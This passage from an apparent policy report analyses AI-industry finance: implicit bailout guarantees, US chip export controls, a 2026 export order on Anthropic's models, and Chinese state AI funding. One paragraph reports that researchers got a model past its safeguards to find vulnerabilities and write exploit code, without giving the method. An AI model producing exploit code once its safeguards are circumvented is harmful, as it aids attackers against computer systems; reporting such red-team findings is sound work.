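A better test would use the bonds of a heavily indebted AI company with no ties to Huang. If lenders had concluded that Washington would protect the whole industry, that company's borrowing costs should have fallen more than those of equally risky companies in other industries.

Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) presents the episode as the first government bailout of the AI industry. On the right, Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026) takes it as proof of how entangled the government has become with AI companies. "Bailout" is a poor word for it, since Nvidia was not short of money and received none. But investors did learn that this president will intervene personally, and within days, when he thinks a fall in AI shares threatens the economy. Putting pressure on a board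 required little of him, however, and he might behave quite differently if a rescue required $100 billion.

### How an expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper

An implicit guarantee is a rescue that investors expect but no government has promised. The classic American example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that borrowed cheaply for decades even though their bonds carried a disclaimer of any government guarantee. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and it eventually put in about $190 billion. The bondholders got their money, but the shareholders lost almost everything.

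A simple loan shows how such an expectation affects interest rates. Suppose that a company borrows for one year. There is a 10% chance that it defaults, in which case lenders recover 40% of the principal (the sum they lent). They could earn 4% on safe government bonds instead, so they will only lend at an interest rate i that gives them at least as much on average:

0.9 × (1 + i) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.04

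The solution is i = 11.1%. Now suppose lenders think that if the company defaults, there is a 50% chance that the government will repay the principal in full. Their average recovery after a default rises from 40% to 70%, and the equation becomes

0.9 × (1 + i) + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.04

which gives i = 7.8%. The company saves 3.3 percentage points although the government has promised nothing and nothing appears in its budget. But there is a cost. On a loan of $1 billion, the government has a 5% chance (10% × 50%) of having to make up a loss of $600 million, so the expected cost to taxpayers is $30 million.

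| Chance of a rescue after default | Interest rate lenders need | Expected cost to taxpayers on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1% | $0 |
| 25% | 9.4% | $15 million |
| 50% | 7.8% | $30 million |
| 100% | 4.4% | $60 million |

These figures assume that lenders care only about the average outcome. Real lenders also want extra payment for bearing risk, so the true effect is probably somewhat larger.

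### Why cheaper debt can mean a bigger crash

Suppose companies could build ten data centres, each costing $1 billion and funded entirely with such loans. If all goes well, the worst would earn 6%, the next 7%, and so on up to 15% for the best. Only four would be worth building at an interest rate of 11.1%, but eight would be at 7.8%.

The four extra data centres are bad investments for the country as a whole. One that earns 9% if it doesn't default, and has a 10% chance of defaulting, returns $1.021 billion on average, which is $19 million less than the $1.04 billion from safe bonds. It still gets built because the expected rescue is worth $30 million, an example of moral hazard.

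If a crash then hits all the data centres at once, lenders and taxpayers together lose $2.4 billion if there are four data centres and $4.8 billion if there are eight. The second figure is probably too low, because selling the used chips from eight bankrupt data centres would push down their price. If that reduced the share of the loans recovered from 40% to 30%, the loss would be $5.6 billion. So expecting a rescue can increase both the damage from a crash and the political pressure for a rescue.

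How much an implicit guarantee matters for AI depends on who is borrowing. Lenders think Microsoft is very unlikely to default, so a guarantee would hardly change its interest rate. The small data centre from earlier, which needs $323 million of revenue a year to break even, falls in the middle. If it borrowed 40% of its cost and the interest rate on that debt fell by 3.3 percentage points, it would need about $311 million, or 4% less. Most of the extra building would come from riskier borrowers with a lot of debt, such as the smaller cloud companies that borrow against their chips.

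The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the expectation of rescue lowered large banks' borrowing costs by about 0.15 percentage points in the United States and by 0.6 to 0.9 points in the euro area. These figures are far smaller than the 3.3 points above, mainly because banks rarely default. With a 1% chance of default instead of 10%, the same calculation gives a saving of 0.3 points, which is between the US and euro-area estimates.

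The advantage also varies greatly over time. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, used 42 statistical models to compare the borrowing costs of large and small American banks. All 42 showed that large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed that large banks paid more. But most of the models predicted that the advantage would return if the risk of default rose to crisis levels. If AI is similar, investors can't learn much from today's calm bond markets about how much they would count on the government in a panic.

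### What the government could do without Congress

Several existing powers would let the president, the Federal Reserve or a federal agency help without a new law:

| Power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | Lend to many companies at once, or buy their bonds | Excludes insolvent companies and rescues of a single company |
| Bank rescue powers | Protect all depositors of a failing bank | AI companies are not banks |
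| Existing contracts and loan programmes | Order more computing, or lend to power plants | Congress has set the purposes and the amounts |
| Review of mergers and foreign takeovers | Quickly approve a sale to an American rival, or block a foreign buyer | Needs a willing buyer |
| Financial regulation | Relax the rules on AI debt | Provides no money |

The Defense Production Act could also pay for some equipment, but its fund is far too small for a large rescue.

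The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power is the most important of these, but the Fed can use it only in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and with the Treasury secretary's approval. After the rescues of 2008, Congress banned emergency loans meant to save a single company. The Fed's rules now require a programme to support a whole market or sector and be open to at least five companies. A programme for data centre debt might meet these conditions, but a loan to save OpenAI alone would not. Borrowers also have to provide enough collateral to protect taxpayers, and used AI chips would make poor collateral just after a crash.

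Such a programme can work even if the Fed spends very little. On 23 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Large companies' borrowing costs fell long before it bought any bonds, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion worth. The Treasury agreed to absorb the first losses, mostly with money from Congress, so the Fed might struggle to repeat this on a large scale if Congress objected.

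The government can also help by changing rules. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which provide cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which rely on measures such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. Its examples include a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and an August decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to exempt some data centre debt from important rules.

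Calling the permitting bill a bailout seems an exaggeration, because Block's categories concern businesses in distress and most data centre companies are still struggling to build fast enough. The SEC's decision is more worrying. If it becomes easier to package data centre loans and sell them to other investors, more pension funds and insurers will probably hold them, and the next government will find it harder to let the borrowers fail.

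### What would need Congress

The government generally cannot buy shares in a failing company with new money, pay off its debts or guarantee its loans unless Congress has provided the money. For a guarantee, though, a 1990 law requires Congress to budget only for the expected loss, not the full amount. If the government guaranteed the principal of $100 billion of loans like the one above, with a 10% chance of default and 40% recovery, Congress would have to provide about $6 billion. The government could therefore support AI borrowing on a huge scale with an appropriation smaller than many that Congress passes every year.

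The next Congress looks unwilling to do even that. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argues that Congress should announce now that it won't pay for a rescue, so that investors reduce their risks before a crisis. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) add a partisan reason. They think President Obama's administration suffered for years because voters believed it had rescued the bankers and left everyone else without help.

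Investors have good reason to doubt such promises. Ruling out a rescue in advance discourages reckless lending, but after a crash that lending has already happened, and a rescue may look like the cheaper option. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial system. Share prices plunged that day, and the House passed an amended version four days later. That December, a bill to help the car industry failed in the Senate, and about a week later President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the fund that Congress had created for banks. Trump has no such fund to draw on, but presidents tend to interpret their powers broadly in a crisis.

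Schiff's promise would be more credible if it came with limits on risk, and he does ask regulators to act before a crisis. A bank that has lent too much to data centres will get help whatever senators said in 2026. If regulators make it lend less now, or hold more capital against those loans, a later Congress may not have to decide whether to rescue it.

### The cases for and against a rescue

One argument for a rescue is the size of AI in the American economy. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a study from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Sacks put the share at half. Estimates differ partly because many chips are imports, which don't count towards American output. Ramzanali also cites a warning that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could wipe out more than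 $20 trillion of American household wealth. He opposes bailouts, but the figures he cites show why a president would feel pressure to act.

These are good arguments for protecting the economy, but protecting AI companies is only one way to do so, and probably not the best. In a recession the government can send money to households, cut taxes or extend unemployment benefits. Ramzanali favours expanding unemployment insurance and creating a public jobs programme for digital work. The government also shouldn't try to restore $20 trillion of share values if shares were overpriced to begin with.

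The argument for government lending is stronger when a company is sound but short of cash. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, had $14 billion of debt at the start of 2026, with nearly a third due within the year, and 2025 revenue of only $5 billion, according to Ramzanali. A company in that position needs new loans to repay the old ones. In a panic, it might find no lender at any interest rate, even if its data centres were worth more than its debts. The government could lend against those data centres at a high interest rate and probably get its money back.

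But officials would have to know which companies were sound, and that depends largely on how long AI chips stay useful. Investors already disagree about whether that is three years or seven. Officials under pressure to act over a weekend would probably choose an optimistic estimate.

Supporters also cite competition with China. The Open Markets Institute replies that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy. This is the weakest part of its case, because it was writing in early 2026, when it could still argue that AI companies had little revenue to show for their spending. AI models and their makers' revenues have grown enormously since. But the institute's conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because AI could be vital to national security without any particular AI company being vital. Sacks made the same point when he ruled out a bailout.

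The Institute also argues, largely correctly, that technology companies are not like banks. Depositors can all withdraw their money on the same day, so fear about one bank can bring down another healthy one. Customers of a failed cloud company move to a competitor. The danger of contagion comes from the companies' lenders, which include the largest banks as well as life insurers and pension funds. A government worried about this could protect bank depositors and insurance customers directly and let the AI companies go through bankruptcy.

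The main argument against any rescue is moral hazard. This applies more before a crash than after one, since a rescue in 2027 cannot change what companies built in 2026. But a rescue could encourage risk-taking in the next boom, as American investors still remember the bailouts of 2008. It may also be unfair, because AI companies' shareholders have made large gains, while taxpayers, many of whom own few shares, would cover the losses.

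Ramzanali concludes that Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or the financial companies that lent to them. If it does provide relief, he wants the public to get something of similar value in return, such as shares. He would also ban chipmakers and cloud companies from buying shares in their own customers if such deals turn out to have caused the crash. In a real crisis, the government would probably not follow his advice on lenders. In 2023 it protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, though the bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure would threaten the financial system.

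### Saving the computers without the shareholders

A company can fail while its computers keep running. With revenue of $270 million a year instead of $323 million, the small data centre is worth about $200 million less than it cost but still easily covers its running costs. Suppose the owner borrowed $1.2 billion of the $1.33 billion cost and put in the other $130 million. Without a rescue, she loses her $130 million, the lenders lose $70 million, and somebody else buys the data centre and keeps it running.

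The government could spend $70 million to save the lenders, or $200 million to save the owner too. The country would have 10,000 working chips with either rescue or with none, so neither would help if the aim is national computing capacity.

Capacity is in danger only if a data centre can't cover its running costs, or is half-built and nobody will pay to finish it. Even then, the government can save the facility without saving the shareholders, much as it did with General Motors in 2009. It put about $50 billion into the company and took 61% of the business that emerged from bankruptcy. The old shareholders got nothing, many of the factories stayed open, and taxpayers lost about $11 billion.

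Ramzanali proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud and continuing to fund AI research that serves the public. The cloud could be cheap. Running the small data centre at full use costs only about $0.57 per chip per hour, compared with the $3.69 that a private owner needs to earn back the full investment. The government would also have to buy the building and chips, but after a crash it might pay only a fraction of their original cost. It would have to act quickly, because chips that last five years would lose much of their value during a long debate in Congress. Cheap public computing would also take customers from the surviving private companies, giving them even less reason to build.

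AI developers are harder to save in this way because so much of their value lies in their staff. A court can keep a data centre running through a bankruptcy but can't make researchers stay. However, researchers can move to other companies without the government's help. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. If OpenAI went bankrupt, its American competitors would probably hire most of its best people within weeks.

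The administration may be more afraid that such people will go abroad. Trump defended his intervention at Nvidia partly by warning that China could make Huang attractive offers. "We have to protect our geniuses," he said. This fear is a reason to help a few people find work in the United States, which would cost far less than repaying their employer's debts.

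## Do export controls raise or reduce AI investment?

So far, US export controls have probably changed where AI investment happens more than how much of it there is. Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business because of them, but other customers have bought almost everything the company could supply. Losing China would hurt Nvidia much more in a slump, when chips would be plentiful. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips and other governments to want computing capacity at home. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, which created a new risk for investors.

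### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence mainly by scoring their speed. The score is the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Any AI chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise wire many small chips together to replace a big one.

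Chipmakers design products to fit just under such limits. Nvidia's H20, made for China, scores about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's score. Yet the H20 is better for some work because its memory is about a fifth faster. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that a chip has to read a language model from memory again for each piece of text the model generates, so memory speed determines how fast the model runs. The limit on calculation speed made it much harder for Chinese companies to train new models, but did far less to stop them running existing ones.

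Companies can still export a controlled chip if BIS grants them a licence. BIS can review applications case by case or with a "presumption of denial", which in practice almost always means refusal. By switching between the two, the government can open or close the Chinese market without changing which chips are on the list. It can also write privately to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment.

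Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only shipments from the United States would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the United States can stop a Taiwanese factory from making a powerful chip for a Chinese customer even if the chip never enters the United States.

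Enforcement is much weaker than these powers suggest, because officials can't easily see where a chip goes after its first sale. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) describes a Singapore-based company that obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly sent them to unknown locations, probably including China. Nvidia's board set up a committee on export controls on 17 November, and government investigations continue.

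The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the prices Goldman Sachs assumes for chips and servers, that much equipment would cost about $40 billion. Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

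### From October 2022 to the rules now in force

The Biden administration introduced the chip controls in October 2022. They originally covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept selling to China. In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange test and added the limits for small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20.

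In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader "AI diffusion" rule. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, extended controls to the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.

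By then Trump had tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. It reversed course in July, and in August it began granting licences on the understanding that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue. This was odd for a security control, because the government would earn money from sales it had considered dangerous in April. The government earned very little, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia's sales of the chip were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

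In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25% share. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS changed its policy in January 2026 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some advanced chips, if exporters meet conditions on security, testing and production. The H200 qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

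On 31 May 2026 BIS said that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. That requirement dates from November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* points out. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, argues that the need for a reminder suggests American companies had been selling such chips to Chinese subsidiaries for over a year. Trump officials disagree about whether this gap ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

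The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country over the internet. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule would bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

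- Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, though qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the controls.

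Data centres with affected Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off.

### What US chipmakers have lost

Nvidia earned $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China in the year to January 2025. When the US began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and orders for parts. It also couldn't ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

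Investors seem to have worried more about future sales than about the write-off. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% the day after it disclosed the requirement, on a day when the Nasdaq fell about 3%. The difference was worth roughly $100 billion, over twenty times the charge. (That is only a rough measure, because other bad news about trade may have hit chip companies harder than the rest of the index.)

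Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter assumes no sales of data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Yet the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, almost as much as in the whole year to January 2025. If China still provided 13% of sales, it would add about $17 billion to that quarterly figure. That estimate is probably too high, since Chinese competitors would have taken some of the market anyway. Nvidia also might not have been able to make that many more chips.

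Suppose Nvidia can have 100,000 chips made, and Chinese companies want 15,000 of them. How many sales the controls cost depends entirely on how many chips everyone else wants:

| Demand outside China | Sales without controls | Sales with controls | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 90,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 70,000 | 85,000 | 70,000 | 15,000 |

The market in 2026 looks most like the top row. Matsuoka describes a severe shortage of memory chips, which make up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and factories that could relieve the shortage will not add much capacity until 2027 or 2028. An H200 made for China would use memory that Nvidia could put in a chip for another customer.

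This only works if Nvidia knows early enough to change what it orders. It had designed the H20 for China and had already bought the inventory when the rules changed, so it couldn't simply sell those chips to Microsoft. Sudden policy changes can therefore be expensive even during a shortage. The table also treats supply as fixed, which is wrong over several years. With additional orders from China, Nvidia might have persuaded its suppliers to build more factories.

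The best-known study of the costs to American suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva. They used supply-chain records to identify American suppliers of Chinese companies that the United States had placed under export controls, and compared them with other American companies. After the government announced controls on a customer, the supplier's shares fell about 2.5% more than the wider market's movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers also received less bank lending, made less profit and employed fewer people than the comparison companies.

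The suppliers stopped selling to some Chinese companies that the controls didn't cover, presumably because they feared the controls would be extended to those companies next. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

Nvidia has had the opposite experience, because it lost the Chinese market just as demand elsewhere surged. The study covers many ordinary suppliers, mostly from before the AI boom, so it is weak evidence about AI chips during a shortage and a better guide to what might happen after a crash. The fall in lending would also matter then. Nvidia doesn't need bank loans (it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone), but smaller companies that make chips, parts or chipmaking machines might.

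The controls have sharply reduced US chipmakers' sales in China but probably reduced their total sales only a little. There is no sign that the controls have made Nvidia more cautious, and its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The lost sales could grow over time, because the controls leave Chinese chipmakers with a large home market without competition from Nvidia, and some of them will eventually sell abroad.

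### China spends more for less computing

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can buy slower Chinese ones. If a Chinese chip costs the same as an H200 but has half the computing power, the company needs 20,000 of them to match 10,000 H200s. Its spending on chips doubles, and it also needs more buildings and electricity. If its budget is fixed, it gets half the computing power. Export controls can therefore raise the amount invested in AI in China while reducing the computing power that each dollar buys.

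Export controls also give China a reason to invest in chip factories. The industry association SEMI counted almost $50 billion of spending on chipmaking equipment in China in 2024, up 35% from 2023. Some of that was stockpiling by companies that expected tighter controls, and much of it was for older kinds of chips. China was also subsidising its chipmakers long before October 2022, so the controls explain only part of the increase. But they have made Chinese companies, which used to prefer Nvidia's chips, far more receptive to self-sufficiency. Beijing now has its own reasons to keep Nvidia out, and the weak sales of the H20 suggest that American licences can't easily reverse this shift.

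Renting chips abroad and smuggling both weakened that incentive. If the November rule works, Chinese companies will have to find more computing at home. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI developers may move training to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would probably mean more data centres in China, with slower chips.

The controls have probably raised Chinese investment in making chips and held back China's computing capacity. They may have raised or lowered total Chinese AI spending, since without the controls, access to better chips might have made many more data centres worth building.

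### Other countries can gain or lose Chinese customers

Until November, US policy let data centres in other Asian countries, such as Malaysia, buy American chips and rent them to Chinese companies that weren't allowed to import them. In effect, the export controls moved some Chinese AI investment to Malaysia.

The November rule puts that business at risk. Suppose the small data centre from earlier is in Malaysia and earns half of its $323 million of yearly revenue from a Chinese company. If it loses that customer and finds a replacement within three months, it loses about $40 million. If it never finds a replacement, its chips are worth about $190 million to an investor instead of the $805 million they cost. The first outcome is more likely in late 2026 because computing capacity is scarce, but the second would be more likely after a crash.

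AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. That is less than 2% of the $765 billion companies are spending on AI this year, and it may overstate the loss, because some of the delayed deals will go ahead with a licence and other customers will want some of the capacity. But much of this business was in a few small countries, where losing it could matter a good deal.

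The exemption for American-owned buyers also affects who invests. Microsoft can presumably still ship chips to its own data centres in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. Some projects may pass from local owners to American ones, with little effect on total investment.

Controls can also lead a government to decide that it needs its own computing capacity. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to the best AI models is now part of national cyber defence and that the United States has shown it can withdraw that access within days. They think only a handful of states could afford to train leading models, because the cost multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Among other measures, they advise the rest to run models on local computers and keep openly available models ready as an alternative.

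Following that advice would mean building data centres, most of which would use American chips. So a country that wants to depend less on the United States may start by buying more Nvidia chips, which BIS can also restrict. Governments have many other reasons to want their own capacity, and nobody has measured how much of their spending is due to export controls. The controls probably raise investment slightly in rich countries that can count on getting licences, and reduce it in places that relied on Chinese customers.

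### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Chip controls have probably helped US AI companies so far. If Chinese companies could buy freely, they would compete for the same scarce chips and push up prices. In the top row of the table above, the controls leave other buyers with 100,000 chips instead of as few as 85,000, a gain of up to 18%. The controls also slow Chinese competitors. But in June 2026 the government applied export controls to an American AI developer's product.

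On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse, to the general public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

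The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if this is right, switching off Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another company's model.

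*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

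Both legal grounds were weak. BIS had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government's underlying worry was better supported, since Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence about the models' hacking abilities supported the finding of risk.

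On 26 June, the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to proactively look for and deal with security problems. Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

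There is no published figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. Even if Fable 5 had been earning at a rate of $10 billion a year, which is a guess for a model that was three days old, Anthropic would have lost about $520 million over the 19 days without it. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have used Anthropic's older models instead.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns of "material revenue losses" from its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning about the June order is that similar actions could happen again and could seriously harm its reputation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable 5 came back. The timing does not show that the suspension caused the slowdown.

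Investors' reactions are also hard to measure, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June. The closest substitute is a set of forecasts in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after selling shares to the public:

| FutureSearch's forecast | Before the order | During the suspension | After the government lifted it |
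|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low estimate (10% chance of less) | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

The middle estimate rose for an unrelated reason, the high price investors paid for SpaceX shares. The low estimate fell by a sixth and then mostly recovered. FutureSearch also cut the chance of a public sale before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. These are one forecaster's judgements, not market prices, but the pattern makes sense because the order made very bad outcomes more likely without changing what most people would expect. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's middle estimate.

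The order may have had more influence on the rest of the industry. Mayer Brown reports that on the day the government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the new system of government review before release as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. If those customers switched, American developers would lose revenue, but running the other models would still require building data centres.

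This kind of risk can reduce investment by raising the return that investors demand. If they wanted 11% a year from the small data centre instead of 10%, it would need revenue of $333 million a year to break even, only 3% more than before. An order that lasted a year would be far more damaging, especially for a developer with large debts and a single leading model. Anthropic doesn't seem to have become more cautious. By late October it had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

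## Does China fund AI regardless of profit?

China's government pays for chip factories and many local data centres with little regard for profit. But private companies, above all ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, pay for most of the data centres behind China's best AI models, and they need to earn the money back. If investors lost confidence in AI, the state would probably keep funding chipmakers while private companies cut their spending. Beijing could afford to replace much of that private money, because China's AI build-out is only about a sixth the size of America's, but a shortage of good chips would limit what the money could buy.

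### National and local funds

Much of the state's direct investment in AI comes through guidance funds, which governments set up to invest in industries they want to promote. Leia Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives the sizes of the main national ones:

| Fund | Started | Announced capital | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund" | 2014 | 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Chips |
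| Big Fund II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | Chips |
| Big Fund III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Early-stage AI companies |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Start-ups in AI, biotechnology and other priority industries |

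Announced capital can take years to reach companies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, still described Big Fund III as "recently activated" in August 2026, two years after its launch. The venture capital fund's regional arms have signed just over 25 deals.

Cities and provinces have their own funds. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* describes Shenzhen's 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. At the end of 2024, China had about 2,000 guidance funds, excluding those for infrastructure partnerships. Their combined target was 10.4 trillion yuan, but investors had committed only 6.4 trillion and had not yet paid in the full amount.

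Money invested is harder to measure. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* estimates that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. Together, the two figures suggest around $20 billion a year for AI, though the periods don't quite match and the definition of AI is very broad.

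In June 2026, Bloomberg (2026) reported that Chinese officials were discussing spending 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of data centres. Government debt and state funds would provide most of the money. At least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). But Trivium China (2026), a policy research firm, notes that officials had projected the same total in January 2025, and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. The plan was still at an early stage in June, so none of this counts as money spent.

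### Loans, vouchers, cheap power and procurement rules

China's largest banks are state-owned and lend to technology companies at low rates. Tencent's typical long-term yuan loan cost 2.8% a year in 2025, while five large American technology companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium Group's research. Most of the difference reflects China's generally lower interest rates rather than a subsidy. State-owned companies get better terms. Rhodium's *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) finds that they receive a rising share of bank lending, and that companies owned by local governments are especially good at pressing banks for lower rates.

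Some state banks now offer "token loans", which are based on a borrower's computing use rather than its property. The typical loan is several million yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese banks launch token loans to fund AI firms* (2026). Five million yuan would buy nine AI chips at the price Goldman Sachs assumes for a chip and its share of a server.

A 500 billion yuan scheme from 2025 is more substantial, though AI is only one of its purposes. China's policy banks, which lend in support of government goals, use it to buy shares in new projects or lend to the projects' owners (Caixin, *Beijing bets on new policy tool to bolster emerging sector investment*, 2025). This money counts as the project's own capital, so the project can borrow more from ordinary banks.

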